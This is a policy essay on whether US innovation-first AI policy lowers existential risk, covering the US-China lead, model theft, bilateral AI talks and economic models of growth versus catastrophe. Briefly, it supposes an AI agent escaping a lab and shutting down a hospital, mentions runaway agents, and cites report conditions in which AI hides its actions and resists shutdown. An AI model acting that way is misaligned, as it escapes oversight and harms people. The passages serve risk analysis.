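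Donald Trump made this argument in September 2026, while the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. America's AI Action Plan had argued the year before that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that in November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to break into computers.

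AI companies have made the same case. In a March 2025 submission on the Action Plan, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who teaches at Peking University, collects and criticizes such statements in his article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

Most of these statements are about national power, but they suggest an argument about existential risk. A government that led in AI might monitor and suppress its opponents so thoroughly that its rule never ended, which would be an existential catastrophe. The leading country can also press others to adopt its safety standards. And a developer with a comfortable lead can stop to test its models, which it may not dare to do with a rival close behind, as in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues.

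David Sacks raised a different objection when he accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "regulatory capture". If Sacks is right, the rules Amodei wants would hold back newer American companies, but it doesn't follow that a Chinese company would overtake the established ones.

The argument from rivalry combines three claims that people often run together:

- American safety rules would slow American developers by more than their lead.
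- China would not slow down too.
- A Chinese lead would carry more existential risk than a faster race.

### The size of the American lead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. Such figures are only a rough measure of the American lead over China, though people often cite them as that lead because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish many of the strongest open-weight models. American companies publish open-weight models too, and a Chinese company may keep its best model closed, in which case the four months overstate China's lag. Unreleased American models can make the figure understate the lag.

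Britain's AI Security Institute compared Chinese models with frontier models more directly and found two of them four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. This is better evidence about the two countries, though it covers only one kind of skill.

Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But a gap in test scores is hard to convert into a lead in time, because two models can both score close to the maximum on an easy test and still differ greatly on harder work. A company can also use distillation, which means training its model on a better model's answers. Its model may then score close to the better one, but the company doesn't thereby gain the ability to build the next one.

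Suppose the lead is somewhere between four and seven months, and Chinese developers continue at full speed whatever American ones do. The effect of a rule then depends on whether it delays releases or slows research:

| Effect of the rule on American developers | Starting lead of 4 months | Starting lead of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Each release waits a month while research continues | US releases stay 3 months ahead | US releases stay 6 months ahead |
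| Research stops once, for six months | China leads by 2 months | US leads by 1 month |
| Research is 5% slower | Lead lasts 80 months | Lead lasts 140 months |
| Research is 25% slower | Lead lasts 16 months | Lead lasts 28 months |

A month's wait before each release doesn't accumulate, because the company can train its next model while officials test the previous one. The voluntary review in Trump's June order lasts at most 30 days, so making it compulsory would not by itself give China the lead. Duties to publish a safety plan or report incidents would slow companies even less. Rules of this kind would probably not eliminate the American lead.

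Much stricter rules probably would hand the lead to China. In Li Gan's model, the shared rule that removed most of the danger also made the takeoff more than four years longer. If only American companies followed that rule, they would lose a seven-month lead. The argument about losing the lead is therefore strongest against the rules that would remove the most risk in that model.

The table is too pessimistic if Chinese developers depend partly on American work. If a 25% slowdown in American research slowed Chinese research by 12.5%, because there was less to copy, a four-month lead would last 32 months instead of 16.

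### Whether a short lead is worth having

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He accepts national security as the goal but disputes three assumptions about how to achieve it: that a lead lasts, that rules greatly slow innovation, and that racing ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. He argues that AI capabilities spread within months, so a country that deregulates gives up lasting safety to move faster for a short time. Its rivals do the same, and all of them end up more vulnerable.

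However, a country can keep its lead even if its capabilities spread quickly. If Chinese developers matched every American model four months after its release, the United States could still remain four months ahead for decades. A four-month lead may matter little at the present pace, but it could matter enormously if automated research compressed years of progress into months, which is the situation that people who want to race have in mind. Abiri replies that racing towards AGI would lead countries to deploy systems they can't control. That is a serious objection, but it depends on how dangerous those systems are, not on how long a lead lasts.

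The loss of safeguards isn't always permanent either. The American government restored some oversight in 2026, but doing so could not have undone a catastrophe that happened in the meantime.

Abiri also argues that good regulation often helps innovation, and he credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. Two successful companies are weak evidence of a general pattern, and Aghion and colleagues found that French labour regulations modestly reduced innovation. But the argument against the Regulation Sacrifice still holds if rules cause a delay shorter than the lead, and many would.

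Even if the United States is well ahead of China, an American company may have little time to use for safety, because its closest competitor may also be American. OpenAI and Anthropic could both be six months ahead of every Chinese developer but only two weeks apart. Neither could then pause for three months without falling behind the other, even though both could pause that long and stay ahead of China. To use the national lead for safety, the companies would have to agree on a pause or the government would have to require one. An innovation-first policy may preserve the lead, but it leaves out one of the main ways of using it to reduce existential risk.

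### Chips and stolen models

Governments can protect a lead without dropping safety rules. The United States limits exports of advanced chips, which developers need in large numbers to train frontier models. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the most advanced that Chinese buyers could get with a licence, and that they had ordered few. He thought China was "probably many years behind" in making its own. But he was defending his government's policy. The low orders may mean that Chinese companies are switching to domestic suppliers, which would make the controls less effective over time.

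Chinese companies could also rent computing power in other countries. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent to Chinese customers. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China had leverage because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

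Export controls show that Washington is willing to limit what American companies sell when it thinks security requires it. They also weaken the claim that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. If limited access to chips holds China back by years, a month of safety testing makes little difference. But the controls may make China less willing to agree to limits on AI. In a November editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), the state-run China Daily accused the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports.

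Theft could quickly erase a lead in AI. A frontier model's parameters fit on ordinary storage devices, and whoever copies them gets the trained model without paying for the training. In 2024 researchers at RAND described 38 ways to steal a model's parameters and concluded that developers could not yet reliably protect them against the most capable states. Abiri cites the scenario *AI 2027* to illustrate how such theft can eliminate a more careful developer's advantage.

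The risk of theft is a reason for at least one kind of safety rule. Strong security takes time and money, and a company in a hurry may put it off. If a rule delayed a release by a month but prevented a rival from stealing the model, it could lengthen the American lead. A government that mainly wanted to beat China would have good reason to copy the European AI Act's duty to protect the largest models from theft, even if it slowed American companies somewhat.

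### Chinese views on slowing down

The Straits Times reported in its September article on Trump that the Chinese government has rejected suggestions of a slowdown. On 14 September, the government updated its AI safety framework out of concern that people could misuse AI against China's political system, ideology and infrastructure. The newspaper added that these safeguards are not meant to hold back companies such as DeepSeek and Z.AI.

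Several prominent Chinese experts also oppose slowing down. DonanımHaber's Turkish news report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* describes a panel in Hong Kong that discussed essays Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had each published on 30 November. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, put development above everything else. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI strategy, said that the pace should depend on scientific evidence and market conditions, not on appeals from powerful people with their own interests.

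The same experts accept a good deal of regulation. Gao would restrict systems that might exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. Gong wants AI regulated like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the panel, said AI systems have already begun to help build their successors.

So the claim that China would not slow down too is well supported if it means that China would not limit the general pace of AI development because American companies ask it to, but doubtful if it means that China would refuse safety standards. Many Chinese services must already pass a security assessment before launch, and Gong's proposal goes beyond anything federal law requires of American developers.

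China might refuse to slow down alone but accept a limit that also bound the United States. Both countries might resemble the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model that slow down only if they expect their rivals to. In that case, both governments would reject a one-sided pause, and each could cite the other's rejection as proof that a pause was impossible.

Amodei has asked for safety standards coordinated among democracies and for negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China. A pact to slow AI development would require each government to check on the other. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. But inspectors in China would miss any computers that Chinese companies rented abroad, and better algorithms could reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, sees a more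 basic obstacle in China's being close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports his view that the September 2026 summit may already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows.

### The US-China dialogue

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit that month, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments would continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was ready to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, according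 to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but he also said that competition would continue. The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed that the next round would be on the 27th. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, had chaired the first round. Both men also manage the trade relationship, so a quarrel over chips or minerals could easily disrupt the AI talks.

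Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Such an understanding could lower the risk of accidental war. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The machine would then in effect be making the decisions,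 even with a person involved in each one.

The incident channel is more promising for handling loss of control. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and shut down a Chinese hospital, a quick warning could help engineers stop it and could keep Chinese officials from mistaking the incident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal requirement, so a president who wanted the channel to work would need at least one binding rule on developers.

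Neither the channel nor the exchange of testing methods would slow anyone down. Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese business magazine Caixin on 24 November, proposed a more demanding agenda in which the governments would next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Common requirements would delay both countries by a similar amount, so neither would fall behind. The experts at the Hong Kong panel might accept such requirements because they favour safety standards. Trump might not, since he told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

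### Comparing a Chinese lead with a faster race

The claim that a Chinese lead would carry more existential risk than a faster race is the hardest to test. Let *h*₁ be the chance that a Chinese developer takes the lead under an American innovation-first policy, and *h*₂ the chance if the United States adopts safety rules. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the existential risk if an American developer leads without and with those rules, and *w* the risk if a Chinese developer leads. The risk that the rules would remove, *a*, and the risk that the innovation-first policy removes by keeping China behind, *b*, are then

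*a* = (1 − *h*₁)(*u*₁ − *u*₂)

*b* = (*h*₂ − *h*₁)(*w* − *u*₂).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the rules cut the risk under American leadership from 5% to 4%, and that China has a 10% chance of leading without them. The rules then remove 0.9 percentage points of risk. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how dangerous a Chinese lead is and how much more likely they make it:

| Risk if a Chinese developer leads | Rules raise the total risk if they lift China's chance of leading above |
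|---|---|
| 5% | Never |
| 8% | 32.5% |
| 20% | 15.6% |

If a Chinese lead were no more dangerous than an American lead without safety rules, the rivalry argument would fail. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead is four times as dangerous should reject any rule that raises China's chance of leading from 10% to 16%.

The best reason to think a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than an American one is that it could lead to permanent authoritarian rule. The Chinese Communist Party already censors the press and monitors its citizens closely, and powerful AI could let it rule without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. But to gain permanent control of the world, it would have to overcome other countries with nuclear weapons and then prevent any revolt from ever succeeding. An American government could also use AI to entrench itself. Courts, elections and a free press make that less likely,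 but they depend on people whose influence AI may weaken.

Open-weight models are another reason why the lead matters. If Chinese companies took the lead and kept publishing their models, nobody could withdraw the most capable system in the world. An American lead gives only limited protection against this, because open-weight models with similar capabilities follow a few months later. Those months are useful if governments and companies spend them repairing software or preparing vaccines.

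The risk of losing control of AI gives much less reason to want the United States to lead. A misaligned system would be dangerous whichever country built it, and Chinese officials have their own reasons to fear technology that escapes the Party's control. American laboratories produced the clearest examples of runaway agents in 2026. Chinese developers might be less careful, but people who make the rivalry argument need evidence of this, and a government's hostility is not evidence that its country's laboratories are careless.

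It is therefore reasonable to set *w* somewhat above *u*₁, though nobody has measured either. For modest rules that leave the United States three to six months ahead, *h*₂ is barely higher than *h*₁, so *b* is close to zero even if a Chinese lead would be very dangerous. If the United States alone paused for several years, *h*₂ could rise past the limits in the table, and the argument from rivalry is strong against such a pause unless China agrees to pause too.

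## Growth, delay and extinction risk in economic models

Premise 5 could be false even if no other country were competing. Faster innovation might get the world through a dangerous period sooner, and it might make societies rich enough to pay for safety. Either would add to *b*, the risk that innovation-first policy removes. People also defend the policy by pointing to the diseases AI could cure and the poverty it could end. Curing cancer wouldn't make an existential catastrophe less likely, so it doesn't affect premise 5, but it could make a higher risk worth taking. Economists have modelled both whether faster innovation lowers existential risk and whether its benefits could justify a higher risk.

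### Getting through a dangerous period sooner

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the fullest argument that faster growth is safer. Its analysis uses the hazard rate, which is the probability of an existential catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before. If *X* is the sum of the hazard rates over all future years, the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−*X*). At a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of survival is 90% over a century and 37% over a thousand years, and it eventually approaches zero. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls towards zero quickly enough to keep *X* finite.

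The danger from having a technology is called state risk. Nuclear weapons, for example, threaten the world every year whether or not anyone is improving them. If all risk is of this kind and depends only on the level of technology, faster progress means less time at each level:

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*)/*Ȧ* d*A*

Here δ(*A*) is the hazard at technology level *A*, and *Ȧ* is how fast technology is advancing at that level. If the world must pass through 50 years with a hazard of 0.3% a year before it becomes safe, the total risk is 14%. If progress were twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 25 years and the total risk would be 7%.

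Permanent stagnation is the worst choice in this model, because the world keeps its present hazard forever. One participant in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* objects that stagnation might be better if the hazard ahead is much higher than today's. In that case stagnation would be safer for a long time, but not forever. If a stagnant world had a hazard of 0.1% a year, it would have a 74% chance of surviving for three centuries, and that chance would keep falling over longer periods. A world that ran a total risk of 30% and then became safe would have a 70% chance of surviving, however long the period.

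Developing a technology can also be dangerous in itself, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. In their formula, ζ is the percentage by which the yearly hazard rises when progress becomes 1% faster. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the time people are exposed to it, so the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by four and the total risk by two. If ζ is below 1, faster progress lowers the total risk.

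Frontier AI involves both kinds of risk. A published open-weight model that helps attackers is a state risk, while training a model whose behaviour nobody can predict is a transition risk. Loss of control, the most plausible route to an existential catastrophe, is largely a transition risk. If developers who hurry also test less, ζ is probably above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous, so their argument is weakest for loss of control.

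The two kinds of risk also explain a disagreement about stagnation. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of an earlier version expected the hazard to fall almost to zero if growth halted for a thousand years, because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. This would be right if all risk came from new inventions, but a world that kept its nuclear weapons would still face the risk of their use.

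Gan's model of an AI takeoff includes both the risk that new models add and the risk from existing ones, along with a stock of safety knowledge that grows over time. A year of safety research at its normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%. A month's delay means that the next models arrive with better safeguards, but it also exposes the world to the current models for another month. With Gan's baseline figures, the first effect is larger. If new models added no danger and existing ones were equally dangerous every month, delay would only add risk.

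Much therefore depends on whether safety improves with technology or with time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it improves with time. The hazard is the technology level multiplied by (1 + *t*)⁻², where *t* is time and the second factor represents steadily improving safety policies. If technology grows like (1 + *t*)^0.5, the total hazard over all time is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving indefinitely. If it grows like (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. AI safety probably depends on both technology and time. Researchers need capable models to study and months to study them, and better models don't make legislatures work faster.

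In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, draws the lesson that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But Trammell and Aschenbrenner also write, in a passage 2PM quotes, that transition risk can limit the safest rate. Zero growth could therefore be too slow for safety while the present pace of frontier AI is too fast.

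### Whether wealth buys safety

The other mechanism in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper depends on government. A planner decides what fraction *x* of potential consumption people enjoy, and gives up the rest for safety, through either spending or bans on risky products. The hazard is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β, where *A* is the level of technology. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles while people consume the same amount, *x* halves, so the hazard also halves (2 × ¼ = ½).

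At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because people are poor and value extra consumption highly. As they get richer, another dollar adds less to their lives and they have a more valuable future to protect, so the planner sacrifices a growing share of consumption. The hazard rises and then falls, a shape economists call a Kuznets curve. They have found a similar pattern in pollution, which often rises as a country industrialises and falls after it becomes rich. Aschenbrenner made the same case for general readers in *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, writing that richer people begin to value life more and invest more in safety.

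In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if extra consumption loses value fast enough as people get richer. Economists measure how fast it loses value with relative risk aversion, γ. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by about γ%. Survival requires γ to be above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5.

Their simulation starts in 1949 and puts today's hazard at about 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks around 2049, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 0.07 points for each year gained. An AI safety rule that delayed all technology by a year could therefore still improve the odds of survival if it removed 0.1 percentage points of risk.

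*AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, concludes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". Trammell and Aschenbrenner caution that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. Growth lowers risk in their model partly because it leads to severe regulation sooner. With the figures in their simulation, technology would allow consumption to grow by 2% a year, but their formulas imply that it eventually grows by only 0.8% because people give up the rest for safety. That is a much larger sacrifice than any frontier AI law requires. A government that promotes growth but keeps refusing safety rules shortens the period of exposure to risk but misses the further reduction in risk that safer policy would bring.

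The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation takes no safety measures until about 2049, which a defender of innovation-first policy could cite as a reason for a country to grow first and regulate later. However, Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of their numbers to make the curve clear, and they describe the complete absence of early safety measures as a potentially unappealing feature of a simple model. With a small change to the hazard formula, the planner would start safety measures earlier.

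The comparison with pollution is also doubtful. City residents can see smog, and they breathe cleaner air after their own government acts. By contrast, a country that makes its AI safer bears the whole burden while the rest of the world gets most of the benefit. In the discussion of the earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, another participant objected that fear of a rival can lead states to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. The United States is far richer than it was in 1949 and still keeps thousands of nuclear warheads.

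According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad objected instead that the 2020 version made risk depend on consumption, when technology is the more plausible cause. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their current model is robust to this criticism, and its hazard does rise with technology. But the model still has a single planner for the whole world, so the objection about rivalry remains.

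### How much risk faster growth would justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for the sake of higher living standards. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a yearly extinction risk of 1% or 2%, figures he invented for illustration. Society chooses how long to run the AI and then keeps the consumption level it has reached. It should continue as long as

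*v*(*c*) ≤ *g*/δ,

where *g* is the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, and *v*(*c*) the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which comes to $250,000 a year for someone with 40 years left. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption.

If the risk is 1%, *g*/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. At a risk of 2%, *g*/δ is 5, and society should stop at once because a year of life is already worth six years' consumption.

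| Relative risk aversion | Years of use at 1% risk | Increase in consumption | Total extinction risk | Years of use at 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

The first two rows differ so much because γ determines how much very rich people gain from consuming more. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so enough growth can compensate for almost any risk. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling that even infinite consumption can't exceed.

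Jones also notes that poorer people would accept more risk. By his formula with γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average would value a year of life at only 2.5 years' consumption, and would keep the AI running even at a 2% yearly risk. Most of the world's people are poorer than the average American, so a calculation based on American figures may overstate their caution. But the risk they accepted would also fall on everyone else.

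A simpler calculation, which is not in Jones's papers, gives the highest acceptable risk for a single choice. Suppose AI would multiply everyone's consumption by *k* for ever, with a probability *p* of killing everyone first, and that the only alternative is to do without it. A year of life is again worth six years' consumption. If γ is 1, a year's well-being is 6 without AI and 6 + ln *k* with it. Taking the risk is worthwhile if (1 − *p*)(6 + ln *k*) is greater than 6, so the limit is

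*p* = ln *k*/(6 + ln *k*).

If γ is 2, well-being with AI is 7 − 1/*k*, and the limit becomes

*p* = (1 − 1/*k*)/(7 − 1/*k*).

| AI multiplies consumption by | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 1 | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| Any amount, without limit | Approaches 100% | Never above 14.3% |

These limits are high compared with the risks that societies accept from power stations or medicines. They are high partly because the calculation assumes that people must either take the whole risk now or never have the technology.

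### Longer lives and future generations

Jones finds that people with γ of 2 or more, who are otherwise cautious, might accept large risks if AI also extended life. Extra consumption matters less and less as people get richer, but extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way, and they directly offset the loss of life in a catastrophe.

The simple calculation shows how strong this effect is. The table assumes γ = 2 and an AI that doubles consumption.

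| What the calculation includes | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Higher consumption only | 7.7% |
| People now alive also live twice as many remaining years | 53.8% |
| The same, for people with 40 years left who discount the future by 2% a year | 36.3% |
| No discounting, and future people, who don't live longer, count nine times as much in total as people now alive | 16.1% |

Counting future generations doesn't always make people more cautious. If AI doubled consumption for everybody who will ever live, the possible gain and the possible loss would grow in proportion, and the limit would stay at 7.7%. Population size and the discount rate cancel out of Jones's first model for the same reason. In the last row of the table, only people now alive get longer lives, but future people also lose from extinction. If future people lived twice as long too, and the number of births stayed the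 same, the limit would return to 53.8%.

A person who cares mostly about people alive today, and expects AI to greatly lengthen their lives, can reasonably accept an extinction risk that someone who cares equally about every generation would find unacceptable, even if the two agree on how dangerous AI is.

### The cost of delay

Most safety rules delay a technology rather than ban it, so they sacrifice much less of its benefit. Suppose that AI would permanently double consumption, that γ is 2, that people discount the future by 2% a year, and that building the AI now carries a 5% risk of extinction. This risk is below the 7.7% limit, so people would rather take it than never have AI. But they would be better off waiting a year if that cut the risk below 4.95%, or ten years if that cut it below 4.4%. If AI would instead multiply consumption by ten, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk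 below 4.84% to be worthwhile, and a ten-year delay below 3.2%.

Delay does more harm if AI could save lives soon. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the eight billion alive. In the extreme case where AI would have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay would have to lower extinction risk by more than 0.75 percentage points to save more of the people now alive than it lost. If AI would have prevented a tenth of them, the threshold is 0.075 points. Both thresholds would be far lower if the calculation included future generations.

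Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of future lives, but in a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence he considers the interests of people now alive. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some great medical advance. He finds that, on many assumptions, people now alive should accept a high risk of catastrophe. He often favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full use, when researchers could study the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by turning into a permanent ban. A government without the power to delay a release could follow his advice only if developers paused voluntarily.

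Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion from a model in which society learns about a technology's dangers over time. As Jones summarises it, delaying adoption may be the best policy if some of the damage is irreversible. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can even be a reason for slower adoption, because society would have more to lose by using the technology widely before learning whether it was safe. The model concerns misuse in particular industries more than extinction, but it shows that large expected benefits don't always justify rapid adoption.

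Natural disasters are a weak argument against delaying AI, though some people think that giving up AI would itself be disastrous. The forum essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes Sam Altman as saying that either people make AGI go well or "we wait for the asteroid to hit." But Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural risk of human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year, so waiting a century would add at most about 0.01 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Dangers people create, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, are a much better reason to want protective technology soon.

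The essay itself points out that regulation probably slowed American economic growth by holding back nuclear power, but that growth and innovation continued in other industries. Slower growth over 45 years was a real loss but not a catastrophe. The precedent is imperfect because AI might speed up research in every industry, while nuclear power mainly supplied electricity.

### How much to spend on safety

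In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) later studied what a society should do if it is going to develop AI anyway. The paper begins with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in reduced economic activity to limit the pandemic. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American's share of a year's GDP.

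The best amount to spend also depends on how well spending works. In the model, the share *s* of GDP that a society should spend satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If effectiveness is 0.01, the risk is 1% and a person's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, the result is about 1.8%.

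Jones's main example assumes a 1% extinction risk over the next decade. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. By Jones's formula, this would reduce the risk from 1% to about 0.67%, while spending 1% of GDP a year would reduce it only to about 0.97%. According to Klement on Investing's *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, the best share is 8.3% with half the initial risk and 29.5% in a version that values future generations.

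Jones also ran the model with many random combinations of assumptions. The average optimal spending was above 8% of GDP, and spending at least 1% was justified in most cases even when the model gave no weight to future generations. The best amount is zero if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how effective safety spending is, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. It is also unclear whether safety researchers could usefully spend even 1% of American GDP, which is more than $310 billion a year. But Stanford GSB (2026) quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and that conclusion holds across most of his assumptions.

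Spending on safety doesn't require slowing AI development, so an innovation-first government could follow much of this advice. The same reasoning also gives a value for a rule that does slow developers. If a rule removed 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk, it would be worth about $10,000 to each person. Spread over ten years, that is $1,000 a year, or roughly 1.2% of annual GDP per person, so the rule could be worthwhile even at a substantial economic cost.

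### What the models leave out of actual policy

Jones's results on spending make it harder to rely on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner. If the best policy would spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, actual governments fall far short of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think this greatly understates the total, since it omits the cost of regulation and of measures that also prevent smaller disasters. Even so, they accept that sufficiently severe and lasting policy failures could reduce or reverse the safety benefits of growth.

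The planner in these models values everyone's survival, knows the hazard and can impose any policy at once, whereas a real government faces elections, lobbying and foreign rivals, and may not learn how dangerous an AI system is until after its release. The models also mostly treat technology as a single quantity, but innovation-first AI policy speeds up one technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their simplest result applies only when everything that affects the hazard advances together. Speeding up vaccines while holding back the tools for engineering pathogens could be safer than changing the speed of both. AI complicates this choice because the same system might help people develop vaccines and engineer pathogens.

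Gan's model of the White House Accord comes closer to actual policy, but it leaves out the benefits of AI to customers and the harm of a catastrophe to everyone else. A model that could judge an actual innovation-first policy would need at least the following:

- how long the forgone rule would have delayed each kind of AI development, and how much AI risk it would have removed
- how much of that risk comes from having AI systems and how much from developing them
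- whether safety research improves mainly with time, money or more capable models
- how governments and rival developers would respond as countries grew richer and new dangers appeared

Without such a model, one can still estimate how much risk a delay would add by leaving people exposed to other dangers. If *D* is the delay in years, *h* is the yearly existential risk from everything except AI, and *f* is the fraction of that risk that AI would remove, the delay adds a risk of about *D* × *h* × *f*. The table uses 0.1% for *h*, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and assumes that *f* is one half.

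| Delay to AI | Existential risk added |
|---|---|
| One month | 0.004 percentage points |
| One year | 0.05 percentage points |
| Ten years | 0.5 percentage points |

Both inputs are guesses, and if other dangers were ten times as large, every figure in the table would be too. On the current figures, and ignoring any effect on rivalry with China, a month of compulsory testing lowers existential risk on balance if it reduces AI risk by more than 0.004 percentage points. A ten-year pause would have to reduce it by more than half a percentage point, or by even more if the pause also delayed the prosperity that might lead governments to pay for safety.

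## How official assessments and expert surveys weigh the danger

Governments need to know roughly how dangerous AI is before they can judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Official assessments mostly describe how AI could cause a catastrophe without estimating how likely one is. Surveys give probabilities, but in one study two groups of forecasters still gave estimates of 0.12% and 20% after discussing the question together. Almost none of this work examines how the risk would change under a different policy, which is needed to compare *R*₁ with *R*₂.

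### The International AI Safety Report

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, is probably the most detailed official review. More than 30 writers summarised research from before December 2025. They discussed AI capabilities up to 2030 but set no end date for the risks, and they gave no probability of extinction or loss of control.

Extinction is within the scope of their work, as a possible result of losing control. Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions for that to happen:

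- AI systems can undermine human control, for example by hiding what they do, carrying out long plans and resisting attempts to shut them down.
- They tend to use these abilities harmfully, either because somebody directs them to or because they are misaligned.
- People give them enough access to cause serious harm, for instance to cloud computers, energy grids or financial systems.

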